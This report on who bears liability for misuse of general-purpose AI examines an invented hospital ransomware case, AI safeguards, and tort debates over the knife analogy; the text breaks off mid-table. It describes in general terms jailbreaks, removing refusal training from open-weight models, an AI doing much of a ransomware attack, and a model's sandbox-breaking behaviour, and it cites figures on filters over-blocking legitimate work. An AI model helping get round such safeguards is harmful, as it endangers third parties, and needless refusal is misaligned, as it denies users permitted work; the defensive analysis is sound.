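# Legal liability and layered defences against the misuse of general-purpose AI

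## What is a dual-use AI capability, and who can prevent its misuse?

A dual-use AI capability is an ability that people can use for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The term comes from arms control, where officials apply it to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as certain chemicals and machine tools. In AI, the usual examples are finding security flaws in software and explaining laboratory methods in biology. When someone misuses such a capability and a stranger is harmed, it raises the questions of who could have prevented the harm and who has to pay for it.

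The questions are hardest for general-purpose AI models, which are trained on broad data and can do many tasks in many products. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three broad categories of risk from such systems: malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society at large. Earlier commercial AI was mostly narrow. As the legal scholar Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a narrow model might drive a car or diagnose a disease, but not both. The maker of a narrow tool can usually foresee how people will use it, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot, which makes it hard to apply laws written for one industry at a time. Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that a system that helps with drug discovery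 may also help someone develop a dangerous compound, and can hack as well as help programmers find their mistakes.

In software security, defence and attack require nearly the same skill. Someone has to find a flaw before it can be repaired, and researchers often show that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Attackers also find flaws and write exploits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer about to fix the code or from someone planning to break into a system that runs it.

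A case from November 2026 shows how little separates defensive from offensive use. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, a researcher at the security firm Calif, working with AI, took an hour to find a serious flaw in the programming language Java and two more to write a first working exploit, at a cost of less than $200. Those figures are Calif's own, and the firm added that no single exploit works everywhere. Oracle, which maintains Java, credited Calif with the discovery and released a fix, and the US federal cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install it at once. Calif also held back the exploits for particular products until users had time to upgrade. An attacker could have found the flaw and written an exploit in the same way, then used it instead of helping to get the flaw fixed. Within days of the warning, Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell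 Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported that outsiders were already trying to exploit the flaw, though nobody had confirmed a successful attack.

AI developers now rate this ability as a danger in its own right. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement under its own rules, but some outside evidence is consistent with it. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating in November,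 and its researchers used that model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, so in this instance the capability made a browser safer.

### The hospital case

Suppose a criminal opens an account with a company that sells a coding assistant. The criminal is the user. The company is the deployer, and it built the assistant on a general-purpose model trained by another company, the developer. The criminal gives the assistant the code of a program used by many hospitals, says that he maintains it, and asks for security flaws. The model finds one and, over further requests, helps him write an exploit. Meanwhile, a researcher reports the same flaw to the program's maker, which releases a fix, but one hospital has not yet installed it. The criminal enters that hospital's network through the flaw, moves from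 machine to machine, encrypts the files and demands a ransom. Staff shut the computers down. Ambulances go elsewhere, and a patient in one of them is treated late and suffers lasting harm. The patient and the hospital are both third parties, meaning people or organisations harmed by an AI system that they did not make, sell or use.

The case is invented, but most of it has happened to real hospitals. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026) reports that the University of New Mexico's health system detected a breach one Monday morning in October 2026. About forty minutes later it told staff to unplug their computers. It also diverted ambulances and cancelled that day's clinic appointments, and its hospitals were open again by the end of the day. The Keene Sentinel's *As Monadnock hospital grapples with ambulance diversion,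 Cheshire Medical feels the strain* (2026) reports a longer disruption at a small New Hampshire hospital, which began diverting ambulances on 9 November after what it calls a cyber incident and still could not offer laboratory or radiology appointments on 2 December. The neighbouring hospital in Keene received so many extra patients that it asked ambulance crews to take less urgent cases to other cities.

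Neither article links the attack to AI. Better evidence of AI involvement comes from a ransomware gang's attack on a group of British schools in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics* (2026), the security company Bitdefender concluded that a person had set the goals and an AI model had done much of the mechanical work. Bitdefender inferred the model's share of the work from the timing of the commands and did not observe it directly.

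Six parties could have prevented the harm in the hospital case, or at least reduced it:

- The developer could have trained the model to refuse to write exploits, or kept that ability for customers whose identity and purpose it had checked.
- The deployer could have checked who was opening the account, and could have noticed a customer who claimed to maintain a program and kept asking how to break into it.
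- The user could have left the hospital alone. He is the only one of the six who meant any harm.
- The software maker could have found the flaw before selling the program, perhaps with the same model, or could have got its fix to customers faster.
- The hospital could have installed the fix, and could have prepared for the day when an intruder got in anyway.
- The police could have caught the criminal after an earlier attack, or seized the servers that he worked from.

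The hospital's preparations do not depend on anybody else in the list. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) describes a hospital in the United Arab Emirates that divides its network into segments, requires a second proof of identity for remote access, keeps regular backups and rehearses recovery. Dividing the network can confine an intruder to one part of the hospital's systems. Working backups weaken a ransom demand because the hospital can restore its files without paying.

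The parties also know different things. The AI companies can read the criminal's requests and the hospital knows its own network, but neither has the other's information. The police usually know nothing until someone calls them. This is one reason for a layered defence, which uses several different barriers so that one can stop a harm that another lets through.

### What technical safeguards do, and where they fail

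The barriers nearest the model are technical safeguards, which limit harmful output. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that check requests and answers, and sometimes the model's internal activity, and block whatever they score as dangerous. In account monitoring, software and staff look for signs of abuse across a customer's conversations, and the company can then restrict or close the account. OpenAI uses all three for Astra, which refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk.

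These measures can determine whether a model will write an exploit. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, sells the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is broadly available, and its filters block exploit writing, most biology research and penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's systems with permission. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations can apply for it through a verification programme.

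Safeguards of this kind have to infer intent from text. The criminal's first message to the coding assistant would not look odd coming from a real maintainer, and a filter cannot check his claim to be one. His later requests for a working exploit are more suspicious, but the researcher at Calif needed one too. Developers have responded by adding trusted access, which gives riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has verified.

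Safeguards also err in both directions, letting through some harmful requests and blocking some legitimate ones. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring can also stop requests that the model does not refuse, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of real attacks that would succeed. OpenAI also warned customers that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the version before it, and says its safeguards are as robust as they were. If so, much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary. However, the robustness claim is Anthropic's own, and the number of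 blocks would also fall if the filters had become laxer.

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model altogether. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, and the developer can then no longer monitor or withdraw it. Filters and account monitoring normally run on the company's servers, so they do not apply when someone runs the model on their own computer. The model's training to refuse certain requests is part of the parameters, but users can weaken or remove it with further training. Some security researchers complain that limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. These researchers want wider access, and their claim comes without a measurement.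 But OpenAI, which has reason to defend its own limits, also expects advanced offensive capabilities to become widely available. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a limited period in which defenders can strengthen their systems first.

### Civil and criminal responsibility

Once harm has happened, the law can hold people responsible through criminal or civil cases. In a criminal case, a public prosecutor brings the charge, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and must usually show a guilty state of mind, such as intent. A person who is convicted can be punished with prison or a fine paid to the state. In a civil case, the injured person decides whether to sue and, in English and American courts, generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. If the claim succeeds, the injured person receives money as compensation.

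One act can lead to both criminal and civil liability. Prosecutors could charge the hospital's attacker with breaking into a computer network and with extortion, and the hospital and the patient could sue him. If he is anonymous, abroad or without money, the patient's lawyer will consider claims against the other companies in the chain and the hospital itself. They usually won't face criminal charges because they intended no harm, but a civil court can hold them liable for carelessness.

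Four terms of civil law recur in every dispute of this kind.

- **Tort.** A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Careless driving that injures a pedestrian is a tort, and so is defamation.
- **Negligence.** Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. To win against the developer, the patient would have to show, among other things, that a careful developer would have acted differently.
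- **Strict liability.** Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. American courts have traditionally reserved it for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that stay dangerous to the neighbours however carefully people carry them out.
- **Product liability.** Product liability is the set of rules that make sellers answer for injuries from defective products. The defect may lie in the manufacture, the design or a missing warning, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI model is a product at all.

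The choice among these rules can decide a case. A developer that tested its model thoroughly and installed the best available filters would have a good defence to a negligence claim, but not to a strict liability claim. Ramakrishnan argues for negligence as the main rule for general-purpose models, though scholars have mostly preferred the alternatives.

Whichever liability rule applies, defences act sooner than courts. A refusal, a filter or an installed fix acts before an attack, and a divided network or a good backup limits the damage during it. A court's judgment may come years later, and money cannot return the time the patient lost in the ambulance. Liability prevents harm only by giving companies that expect to pay for injuries a reason to spend money on avoiding them. Bourgon, who told the Canadian committee that he was speaking a little outside his field, called liability a useful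 tool that would not settle his larger worries about increasingly powerful systems. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their own models and disclosing what they find, so he also wants regulation that applies before anyone is harmed.

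## Is a general-purpose AI model like a knife?

When someone stabs a stranger, the victim's family does not normally sue the knife's maker. The attacker chose the harm, and the maker sold a tool that thousands of people use to cut vegetables. Opponents of liability for AI developers often reason from this case. If a general-purpose model is a tool like a knife, the criminal in the hospital case should answer for the attack, and the developer should answer only for its own faults, such as a coding assistant that deletes an honest customer's files.

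### The case for holding only the user responsible

The argument is strong. Any knife sharp enough to cut meat can also cut people, and the maker does not know which customers will turn violent. If it had to pay for every stabbing, it could only raise its prices or stop selling knives. Either would hurt cooks, and an attacker could still use another weapon, such as a screwdriver.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, made the same case for software during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of certain large models. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) compares an AI model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser. Howard argued that the creator of a model, like the creator of a browser, cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it. He also argued that if creators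 of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the use of AI in risky fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, but not the development of models.

Two months later, Howard (2024) added a technical reason in *Politicians can't change math*. Nobody can guarantee that a released model is harmless, because whoever has the model can change it. By his account, the bill would have required developers to assure the state, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even after someone had altered up to a quarter of its parameters. He is right that no developer could honestly give that assurance for a capable model, but his objection applies only to rules that demand guarantees, and most liability rules do not. Carmakers, for example, are liable for defective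 brakes even though they cannot guarantee that their cars will never crash.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, made a shorter version of the argument. They said that making cars, ladders, knives or printing presses robust to misuse is not the manufacturer's job, and that the opposite view ignores people's agency. They accepted that a carmaker should pay when a battery catches fire because of poor quality control, but not when a drunk driver hits a tree. The commenter was responding to the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had proposed making AI companies liable for harms such as deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people.

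### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, replies that he used to share the commenter's view but now thinks it is the wrong way to look at products in general. He bases his argument on three principles.

Wentworth's first principle is that user errors are often design problems. He gives the example of an aeroplane, possibly the B-52 bomber, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land. People blamed the pilots, but the remedy was a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever, so that a distracted pilot could feel which lever he was holding. Among many users, some will always be tired or careless, so a maker that relies on everyone being careful will predictably see accidents. Wentworth extends this to deliberate misuse. Somebody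 will certainly misuse a widely available product, and he thinks only a design that resists misuse can prevent the harm.

The second principle is that liability is not a ban. Wentworth borrows an example from the economist David Friedman, in which sparks from a steam train set fire to the crops beside the track. A government could ban the trains, but trains may be worth far more than the crops they burn. If the railway has to compensate the farmers instead, it can keep running and pass some of the cost to its passengers. It will close only if the fires cost more than people are willing to pay for the trains.

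The third concerns who should pay. The economist Ronald Coase argued that who is liable does not affect efficiency so long as everyone can bargain freely and at no cost. Suppose the cheapest way to prevent the fires is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. He will plant it in either case, because a liable railway will pay him to, and if he is liable he will want to avoid the losses himself. But real bargaining is expensive, and strangers cannot bargain before an accident that neither expects. So Wentworth suggests, as a loose rule, putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

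Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, or the cheapest cost avoider. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in articles in the 1960s and in his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the most important work on tort theory of the preceding fifty years. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains that, in some situations, the party that can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply should pay to prevent it. According to Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi wanted to replace the search for fault with simpler strict liability rules aimed at this party. He hoped to minimise the total of three costs: injuries and the precautions against them, the spreading of risk, and the running of the legal system.

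Wentworth combines these principles to argue that a product's maker should pay for the harm its misuse causes. Any single user could easily avoid misusing the product, but millions of users will never all do so, and only the maker can realistically reduce misuse across the whole population. He expects that if carmakers paid for ordinary road accidents, they would act as insurers and charge safer drivers less. They would also have adopted seat belts and airbags sooner, and might now fit sensors that detect alcohol in the air near the driver's seat.

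Wentworth's real-world example is workers' compensation. About 150 years ago, factory workers mostly bore the cost of their own injuries, and lost fingers and limbs were common. The law then made employers pay a fixed sum for each kind of injury, whoever was at fault, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. Companies kept hiring, but they also put guards on machines and pushed workers to use them, and accident rates fell. Wentworth takes this history from an essay by Jason Crawford and does not separate the effect of the law from other changes in factories at the time. The example also fits his argument better than a case involving a criminal user would, because an employer runs the factory and can give its workers orders, and the scheme makes an exception for wilful misconduct.

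Wentworth's proposal excludes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the actual loss to punish a defendant, because a large enough penalty works like a ban. He also wants defendants to be liable even if they followed the right procedures, since that defence leads doctors who fear lawsuits to order tests that protect them in court but do nothing for the patient. American law does not currently work this way, as one commenter pointed out, and changing it would be a large project.

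Wentworth applies this reasoning to AI through a comparison with Photoshop. Someone had objected that if Adobe were liable for teenagers who forge driving licences, all legal graphics software would be terrible for ever. Wentworth expects that Photoshop would instead become slightly more expensive and would try to detect images of licences, or that customers who hated such checks would pay extra to avoid them. He expects AI companies to respond similarly, at first passing on the cost of deepfakes, then getting to know their customers, shutting out the worst of them and making their models harder to jailbreak.

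### Error and malice

The rubber wheel works because tired pilots do not try to defeat it. A commenter under Wentworth's post said the argument's vital error was to treat malice like a mistake. A designer can fix a common mistake once and spare every user constant care, but a malicious user looks for a way round each fix. That user can prevent the harm simply by choosing not to cause it, so if liability belongs with the party who can prevent the harm most easily, it belongs with the wrongdoer. The commenter added that malicious damage has practically no upper limit, so a single attack could bankrupt a company whose product does far more good than harm.

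The objection is strong against a maker of knives or ladders, who cannot respond to a criminal's next move once the product is sold. But a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change its filters the same day it discovers a new jailbreak. The commenter was therefore mistaken to assume that such a company is in the same position as the knife maker. Attackers will still get past some filters, but the company can keep responding.

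Wentworth partly conceded in his reply. He proposed that the seller should still pay for all the damage, including deliberate damage, but could then sue the person who caused it. The wrongdoer would end up paying for small harms, as he should. The seller would bear the loss mainly when a customer did more damage than he could ever pay for, which is a long-standing problem in law. Wentworth's main example was guns. He wrote that if a product lets a customer with little money do enormous harm, the seller should know its customers and insure the rest of the world against them.

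Another commenter pointed out an awkward consequence of the revised rule. If Bill Gates murders people with a chainsaw, the manufacturer can recover its losses from him, but it can't if the murderer is an ordinary person. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to charge rich customers less.

### The heirloom and the vault

Even if someone other than the wrongdoer should be second in line to pay, that need not be the manufacturer. The critic of the malice argument thought the victim could more often prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because the victim is closest to it. For example, putting a valuable heirloom in a vault costs less than designing a backpack that cannot carry stolen heirlooms. The critic added that nobody proposes making the shoemaker pay because the thief wore shoes.

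The hospital case fits this objection fairly well. The hospital could have prevented the intrusion by installing the fix, and a rule that made the developer pay for all the harm would give it less reason to install the next one. But the patient in the ambulance could not inspect the hospital's network or choose which software it ran, so for her injury the cheapest avoider must be one of the other parties. The hospital also could not have installed a fix if nobody had yet reported the flaw.

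Both sides also tend to assume that there is one cheapest avoider and that everyone knows who it is. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, shows that the rule can fail to produce the cheapest prevention when either of two parties could have stopped the accident. Neither can observe beforehand what precautions would cost the other, so they can't tell which of them is the cheapest avoider or how a court will decide. The hospital and the AI company are in much the same position. The hospital might guess that the company's filters are the cheaper precaution, the company might guess that the hospital's updates are, and a court would decide only after the attack.

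The commenter preferred a list of reasonable precautions for the manufacturer, which would be liable only if it had skipped a relevant one. This is close to a negligence standard, and it gives victims a reason to be careful too. Wentworth had already complained that doctors game such lists. The commenter accepted that the list would be imperfect, but thought it would do less damage than making any one party pay for everything.

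### Should Boeing have paid for the September 11 attacks?

Boeing made the airliners that hijackers flew into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. One commenter asked Wentworth whether the attacks should have bankrupted the company, if makers must pay for deliberate misuse of their products.

In the discussion that followed, one participant multiplied about 3,000 deaths by a typical life insurance payout of $150,000 and got roughly half a billion dollars, which Boeing could have paid easily. Others replied that juries award far more. At $12.5 million for each death, the total is $37.5 billion, comparable to Boeing's stock market value in 2001. Another participant cited a study that put the damage in New York City alone at about $35 billion. These were quick estimates in an online argument, but they show that whether Boeing could have paid depends heavily on how courts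 value a life.

A defender of the rule said that the size of the bill is beside the point. Airliners are worth far more to the world than the attacks cost, so manufacturers would buy insurance, charge more for aircraft and carry on. The best reply is that honest passengers would pay more without being any safer. Suppose that each car has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone and the maker pays $10 million for each death. The price of a car rises by $1,000, people buy fewer cars, and fewer people die. But if aircraft become more expensive, people fly less and the number of terrorists stays the same.

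This reply is weaker if the manufacturer can make misuse harder without reducing honest use. Stronger cockpit doors make a hijacking harder and cost passengers very little. A rule that pushed manufacturers towards such doors would have been useful, but one that only made flights more expensive would not. AI developers have similar measures, such as trusted access. Filters also block some honest customers, though, and that loss should be counted when deciding who can prevent the harm most cheaply.

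### The model as a component

Other critics reject the comparison with products altogether. According to one commenter under Wentworth's post, a model such as Meta's Llama 2 is more like steel or plastic, a material that other companies use to make chatbots, tutoring tools and flashcard apps. Nobody makes a steel company insure against every misuse of its steel. Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) makes the related point that a model's parameters cannot do anything on their own. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a commentary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, compares models to electric motors. An inspector cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and the same motor could go into something harmful. The article follows the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in treating safety as a property of applications and not of models.

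The steel comparison is less one-sided than it looks. A participant in the discussion pointed out that lawyers for steel buyers and sellers routinely negotiate over who will pay if something goes wrong. An AI developer and a deployer can do the same, but not with the patient, who is not a party to their contract.

The component argument is stronger when the deployer adds more to the model. A company that turns a model into a flashcard app has made most of the decisions that affect its users, so it is reasonable to look to that company first. But the company that sold the coding assistant to the criminal may have added little more than an interface and a subscription. The developer gave the model its ability to find flaws and write exploits, and decided how readily the model would use it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their own models directly to users, so they often make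 both the component and the finished product.

### Where the comparison with a knife holds

A general-purpose AI model resembles a knife in some ways and differs in others, so analogies of this kind are hard to settle in general. The table compares six tools on the features that matter most for whether the seller should share responsibility. The entries are rough judgements.

| Tool | Largest harm one user can do | That harm against the user's wealth | Can the seller see the use? | Can the seller stop it later? | Does the tool act on its own? |
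|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | A few deaths | Above most people's wealth | No | No | No |
| Chainsaw | A few deaths | Above most people's wealth | No | No | No |
| Car | Dozens of deaths, if someone drives into a crowd | Far above | Partly, if the car sends data to its maker | Rarely | Only with automated driving |
| Gun | Dozens of deaths | Far above | No | No | No |
| Hosted model (runs on the company's servers) | Possibly attacks on many organisations at once, with no agreed upper limit | Possibly thousands of times as large | Yes, the requests and answers, but not the purpose | Yes, by closing the account or changing the filters | Yes, if someone connects it to other software |
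| Open-weight model | The same as for a hosted model of equal ability | The same | No | No | Yes, if someone connects it to other software |

The tools differ less in the wealth column than Wentworth's discussion of guns suggests. One participant in that discussion found that typical payments for a wrongful death range from $250,000 to more than $3 million, more than most people could pay. So a single killing with a kitchen knife usually does more harm than the killer can pay for. If that were enough to make a seller liable, knife sellers would be liable too, which few people would accept. Some other difference between knives and guns must matter, most likely scale. A person with a gun can kill many more people in a few minutes, and a criminal with a capable model might attack many hospitals in one night.

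The biggest difference between a knife and a hosted model is how much the seller can see after the sale. A knife shop does not normally see how its customers use their knives, whereas the coding company could learn from the criminal's later requests. One of Wentworth's critics argued that a chainsaw cannot detect misuse, and added, fairly for 2023, that a model in a new session lacks the context to recognise a suspicious request. Account monitoring now supplies some of that context, though it cannot establish what a customer intends.

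A knife does nothing until somebody moves it, whereas a model can carry out a task in many steps once a person has given it a goal. The ransomware attack on the British schools appears to have worked this way. The attacker was no less guilty for that, but part of the skill the crime needed came from the tool. Stabbing someone takes very little skill, so a knife adds little in this respect, while a model may let people commit crimes they could not have managed before.

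The knife comparison works best for modest abilities that are already widely available. If a model explains something a criminal could find in any textbook, its developer is in much the same position as a knife seller whose refusal would only send the attacker to another shop. The comparison works less well for abilities that criminals can get only from a handful of companies, because a refusal might then prevent the crime.

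Open-weight models are the hardest to classify. Like knife makers, their developers cannot see what users do or stop them afterwards, and this is where Howard's argument is strongest. Many such models are also free, so developers cannot pass on the cost of liability through the price, as Wentworth's reasoning requires. But developers know all this before they release a model, and anyone can copy a downloaded model as often as they like, which is not true of a knife. The developer has one chance to decide whether a dangerous ability becomes available to everybody, and that decision deserves more care than the sale of a single knife. Being unable to intervene later is therefore a poor excuse for not having tested the model first. This does not mean the developer should pay for everything that follows, since open release also lets defenders study and use the model.

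### Personal responsibility

The knife comparison also has a moral justification that does not depend on who can easily prevent harm. The criminal in the hospital case knew what he was doing and could have stopped at any point, yet Wentworth's first principle tends to treat him as a predictable hazard of selling software, like bad weather. It also shifts the burden onto people who did nothing wrong. If the developer pays and raises its prices, a student who uses the model for homework helps to pay for the ransomware attack. A person can reasonably find that unfair even if making the developer pay leads to fewer attacks.

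Anglo-American law gives this intuition considerable weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a later person's act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. Broadly, the later person must act voluntarily, with great culpability (usually with intent) and for reasons the first person did not supply. The philosophers of law H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended rules of this kind as common sense, on the view that a free choice counts as the cause of what follows. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for their claim that people pick out causes this way, though these ordinary judgements could be mistaken.

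Someone who sells a knife can do wrong even though the killer who uses it is fully to blame for the killing. Suppose a customer in a kitchen shop asks for a knife that will go through a man's ribs and explains that he means to kill his neighbour that evening. If the shop assistant sells it to him, most people would say that the assistant did something terrible too. The shop normally escapes blame because it doesn't know what its customers plan, not simply because somebody else does the stabbing. So the knife comparison gives a reason to blame an AI company that reads a clear statement of criminal purpose and goes on helping.

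Blaming the company does not reduce the criminal's blame. If two people independently poison the same man, and either dose would have killed him, each is fully guilty of murder. Likewise, the criminal is just as guilty of the attack on the hospital whether the coding company watched him carefully or ignored him. The company's own blame depends on what it knew and what it could reasonably have done. It deserves some blame if it ignored an obvious pattern of abuse, but may deserve none if the criminal fooled a careful system.

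Compensation is different, because the patient's losses are a limited sum. One commenter suggested to Wentworth that a victim should be able to collect the full amount from both the user and the manufacturer. Another answered that this would pay people a bounty for being harmed. If the patient recovers her losses only once, the court can still make the criminal pay first and turn to the company only for what he cannot cover, provided that the company itself did something wrong.

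## What does a locked door show about layered defences?

People lock their front doors even though an experienced burglar can get through most of them, and they do not rely on the lock alone. An AI model's filters are similarly useful even though some users will find a way past them.

### What a lock does

A lock stops a casual thief and slows a determined burglar, who must spend time and effort to get past it and usually makes some noise. Forcing the lock also makes his purpose plain. An intruder can claim that the door was open and he had the wrong house, but that excuse is hardly believable if he broke the lock. In English law, burglary usually requires entering a building as a trespasser and an intent such as stealing, so a broken lock also helps the prosecutor.

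A model's refusals and filters work much like a lock. Someone who asks for an exploit on impulse gets a refusal and may give up. A determined user has to keep rephrasing the request, and each failed attempt leaves a record that the company can review. If they get through by disguising what they want, they will find it hard to claim later that they thought the request was allowed. But a bypassed safeguard is weaker evidence of bad intent than a broken lock, because security researchers also break safeguards to report the weaknesses, and honest customers rephrase requests that a filter has wrongly blocked.

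Delaying a burglar helps only if somebody comes. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes this point about nuclear sites, which have to detect, delay and defeat attackers. Even the best guards are no use if the attackers go undetected or finish before the guards arrive. At a house, several people share this work, and each has a rough counterpart in the hospital case.

| Around the house | What it adds to the lock | Counterpart in the hospital case |
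|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | They may notice a break-in that takes several minutes | Staff who monitor accounts at the AI company, and staff who watch the hospital's network |
| Police | They can interrupt the burglar or find him later | The hospital's own response team during the attack, and the police afterwards |
| Insurance | It pays for the loss, and the insurer may insist on a decent lock | Insurance against cyberattacks, with similar conditions |
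| The law of burglary | It punishes the break-in even if the burglar leaves with nothing | Laws against unauthorised access to computers, which apply even if nobody pays the ransom |

Unlike a householder's lock, which protects the person who bought it, an AI developer's filters mostly protect strangers. The hospital's equivalent of a door lock is its updated software and divided network. The developer's filter is more like a lock on the cupboard where a hardware shop keeps its bolt cutters. The shop has less reason than the householder to buy a good lock, unless the law or its reputation gives it more reason to.

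### Evidence from burglary

It is hard to tell whether locks prevent burglary, because people who expect burglars buy more locks. Simply comparing homes with and without security devices can therefore make the devices look useless or even harmful. A Dutch building rule helps avoid this problem. From 1 January 1999, builders in the Netherlands could get a permit for a new home only if they fitted certified burglary-resistant locks and window and door frames. People in these homes had better security because of when the homes were built, not because they feared burglary.

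In *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, Vollaard and van Ours (2011) used crime surveys to compare homes built before and after the rule took effect. They estimate that it cut the yearly risk of burglary in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%, a fall of 26%. They found no evidence that burglars switched to older homes or stole bicycles instead. This may be partly because most Dutch homes are built in groups of twenty or more, so the neighbours had the new locks too. An AI company whose competitors have weaker filters lacks this advantage, because a criminal can easily switch to another model.

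The Inter-American Development Bank's *Regulation of Built-In Home Security (Netherlands)* reports that the rule had no significant effect on attempted burglaries. The locks therefore seem to have worked mainly by making more attempts fail rather than by deterring burglars. This fits interviews with 50 offenders cited in *The effectiveness of burglary security devices* (Tseloni, Thompson and colleagues, 2016). The offenders rarely mentioned security when they described how they chose a house, and they said householders were too careless about locking up for the devices to put them off.

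Tseloni and colleagues also measured how devices work together, using survey data on about 37,000 households in England and Wales. Compared with households that had no devices, those with only door locks had about 2.8 times as much protection against burglary, and those with only outdoor lights about 3 times. Households with window and door locks had 12.5 times as much, and those that also had indoor and outdoor lights had 49 times as much. According to *Which security devices reduce burglary?* (Thompson, Tseloni and Tilley, 2018), locks restrict access, while lights make a house look occupied and an intruder easier to see. A burglar who can deal with one still has to deal with the other.

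Adding devices did not always increase protection. Households with both kinds of lock and outdoor lights scored 34, but those that also had an alarm scored only 16.5. Households with only an alarm did slightly worse than those with no devices. Tseloni and colleagues suggest that an alarm may signal that there are valuables inside or make its owners careless, or that some owners bought one after an earlier burglary. These households chose their own security, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the Dutch study, and the score of 49 is based on only 14 burgled households.

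### Defence in depth and Swiss cheese

Layered defence in AI is based on what engineers call defence in depth, the use of several barriers. This idea has long been central to nuclear reactor safety. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) identifies closely related approaches in aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity, where a single failure can kill many people.

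The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known picture of layered defences when he compared barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that every slice has holes, which open and close over time, and that harm results only when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason also distinguished active failures, which are the immediate mistakes, from the latent failures behind them, such as poor design or bad management. In the hospital case, the active failure is a technician overlooking a security update, and the latent failure might be a budget that leaves one technician to look after hundreds of machines.

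Bengio and colleagues apply both ideas to general-purpose AI. They compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are not completely effective individually but together cut the risk of infection substantially. Their layers extend to controls outside the model, including on the materials needed for a biological attack. They expect layering to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and less with risks to society at large.

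Reason was explaining accidents, such as medical errors, in which the holes line up by chance. His picture needs correcting to fit misuse, because a criminal looks for the holes and, if he finds one, comes back to it. Bunn makes the same distinction between random hazards and intelligent attackers, who may think of a method the designers never considered. He notes that security planners often use "red teams", people who play the attackers, to find the holes first.

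### A thousand attempts

An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model against organisations like the hospital. Each layer stops a share of the attempts that reach it: the model's safeguards stop 90%, account checks 50%, the target's own security 80%, and detection and response 50%. If every attempt faces the same odds, five succeed.

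Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled attackers who always get past the safeguards and the account checks.

| Layer | Share stopped | Left if all face the same odds | Casual attempts left | Skilled attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Safeguards | 90% | 100 | 98 | 20 |
| Account checks | 50% | 50 | 49 | 20 |
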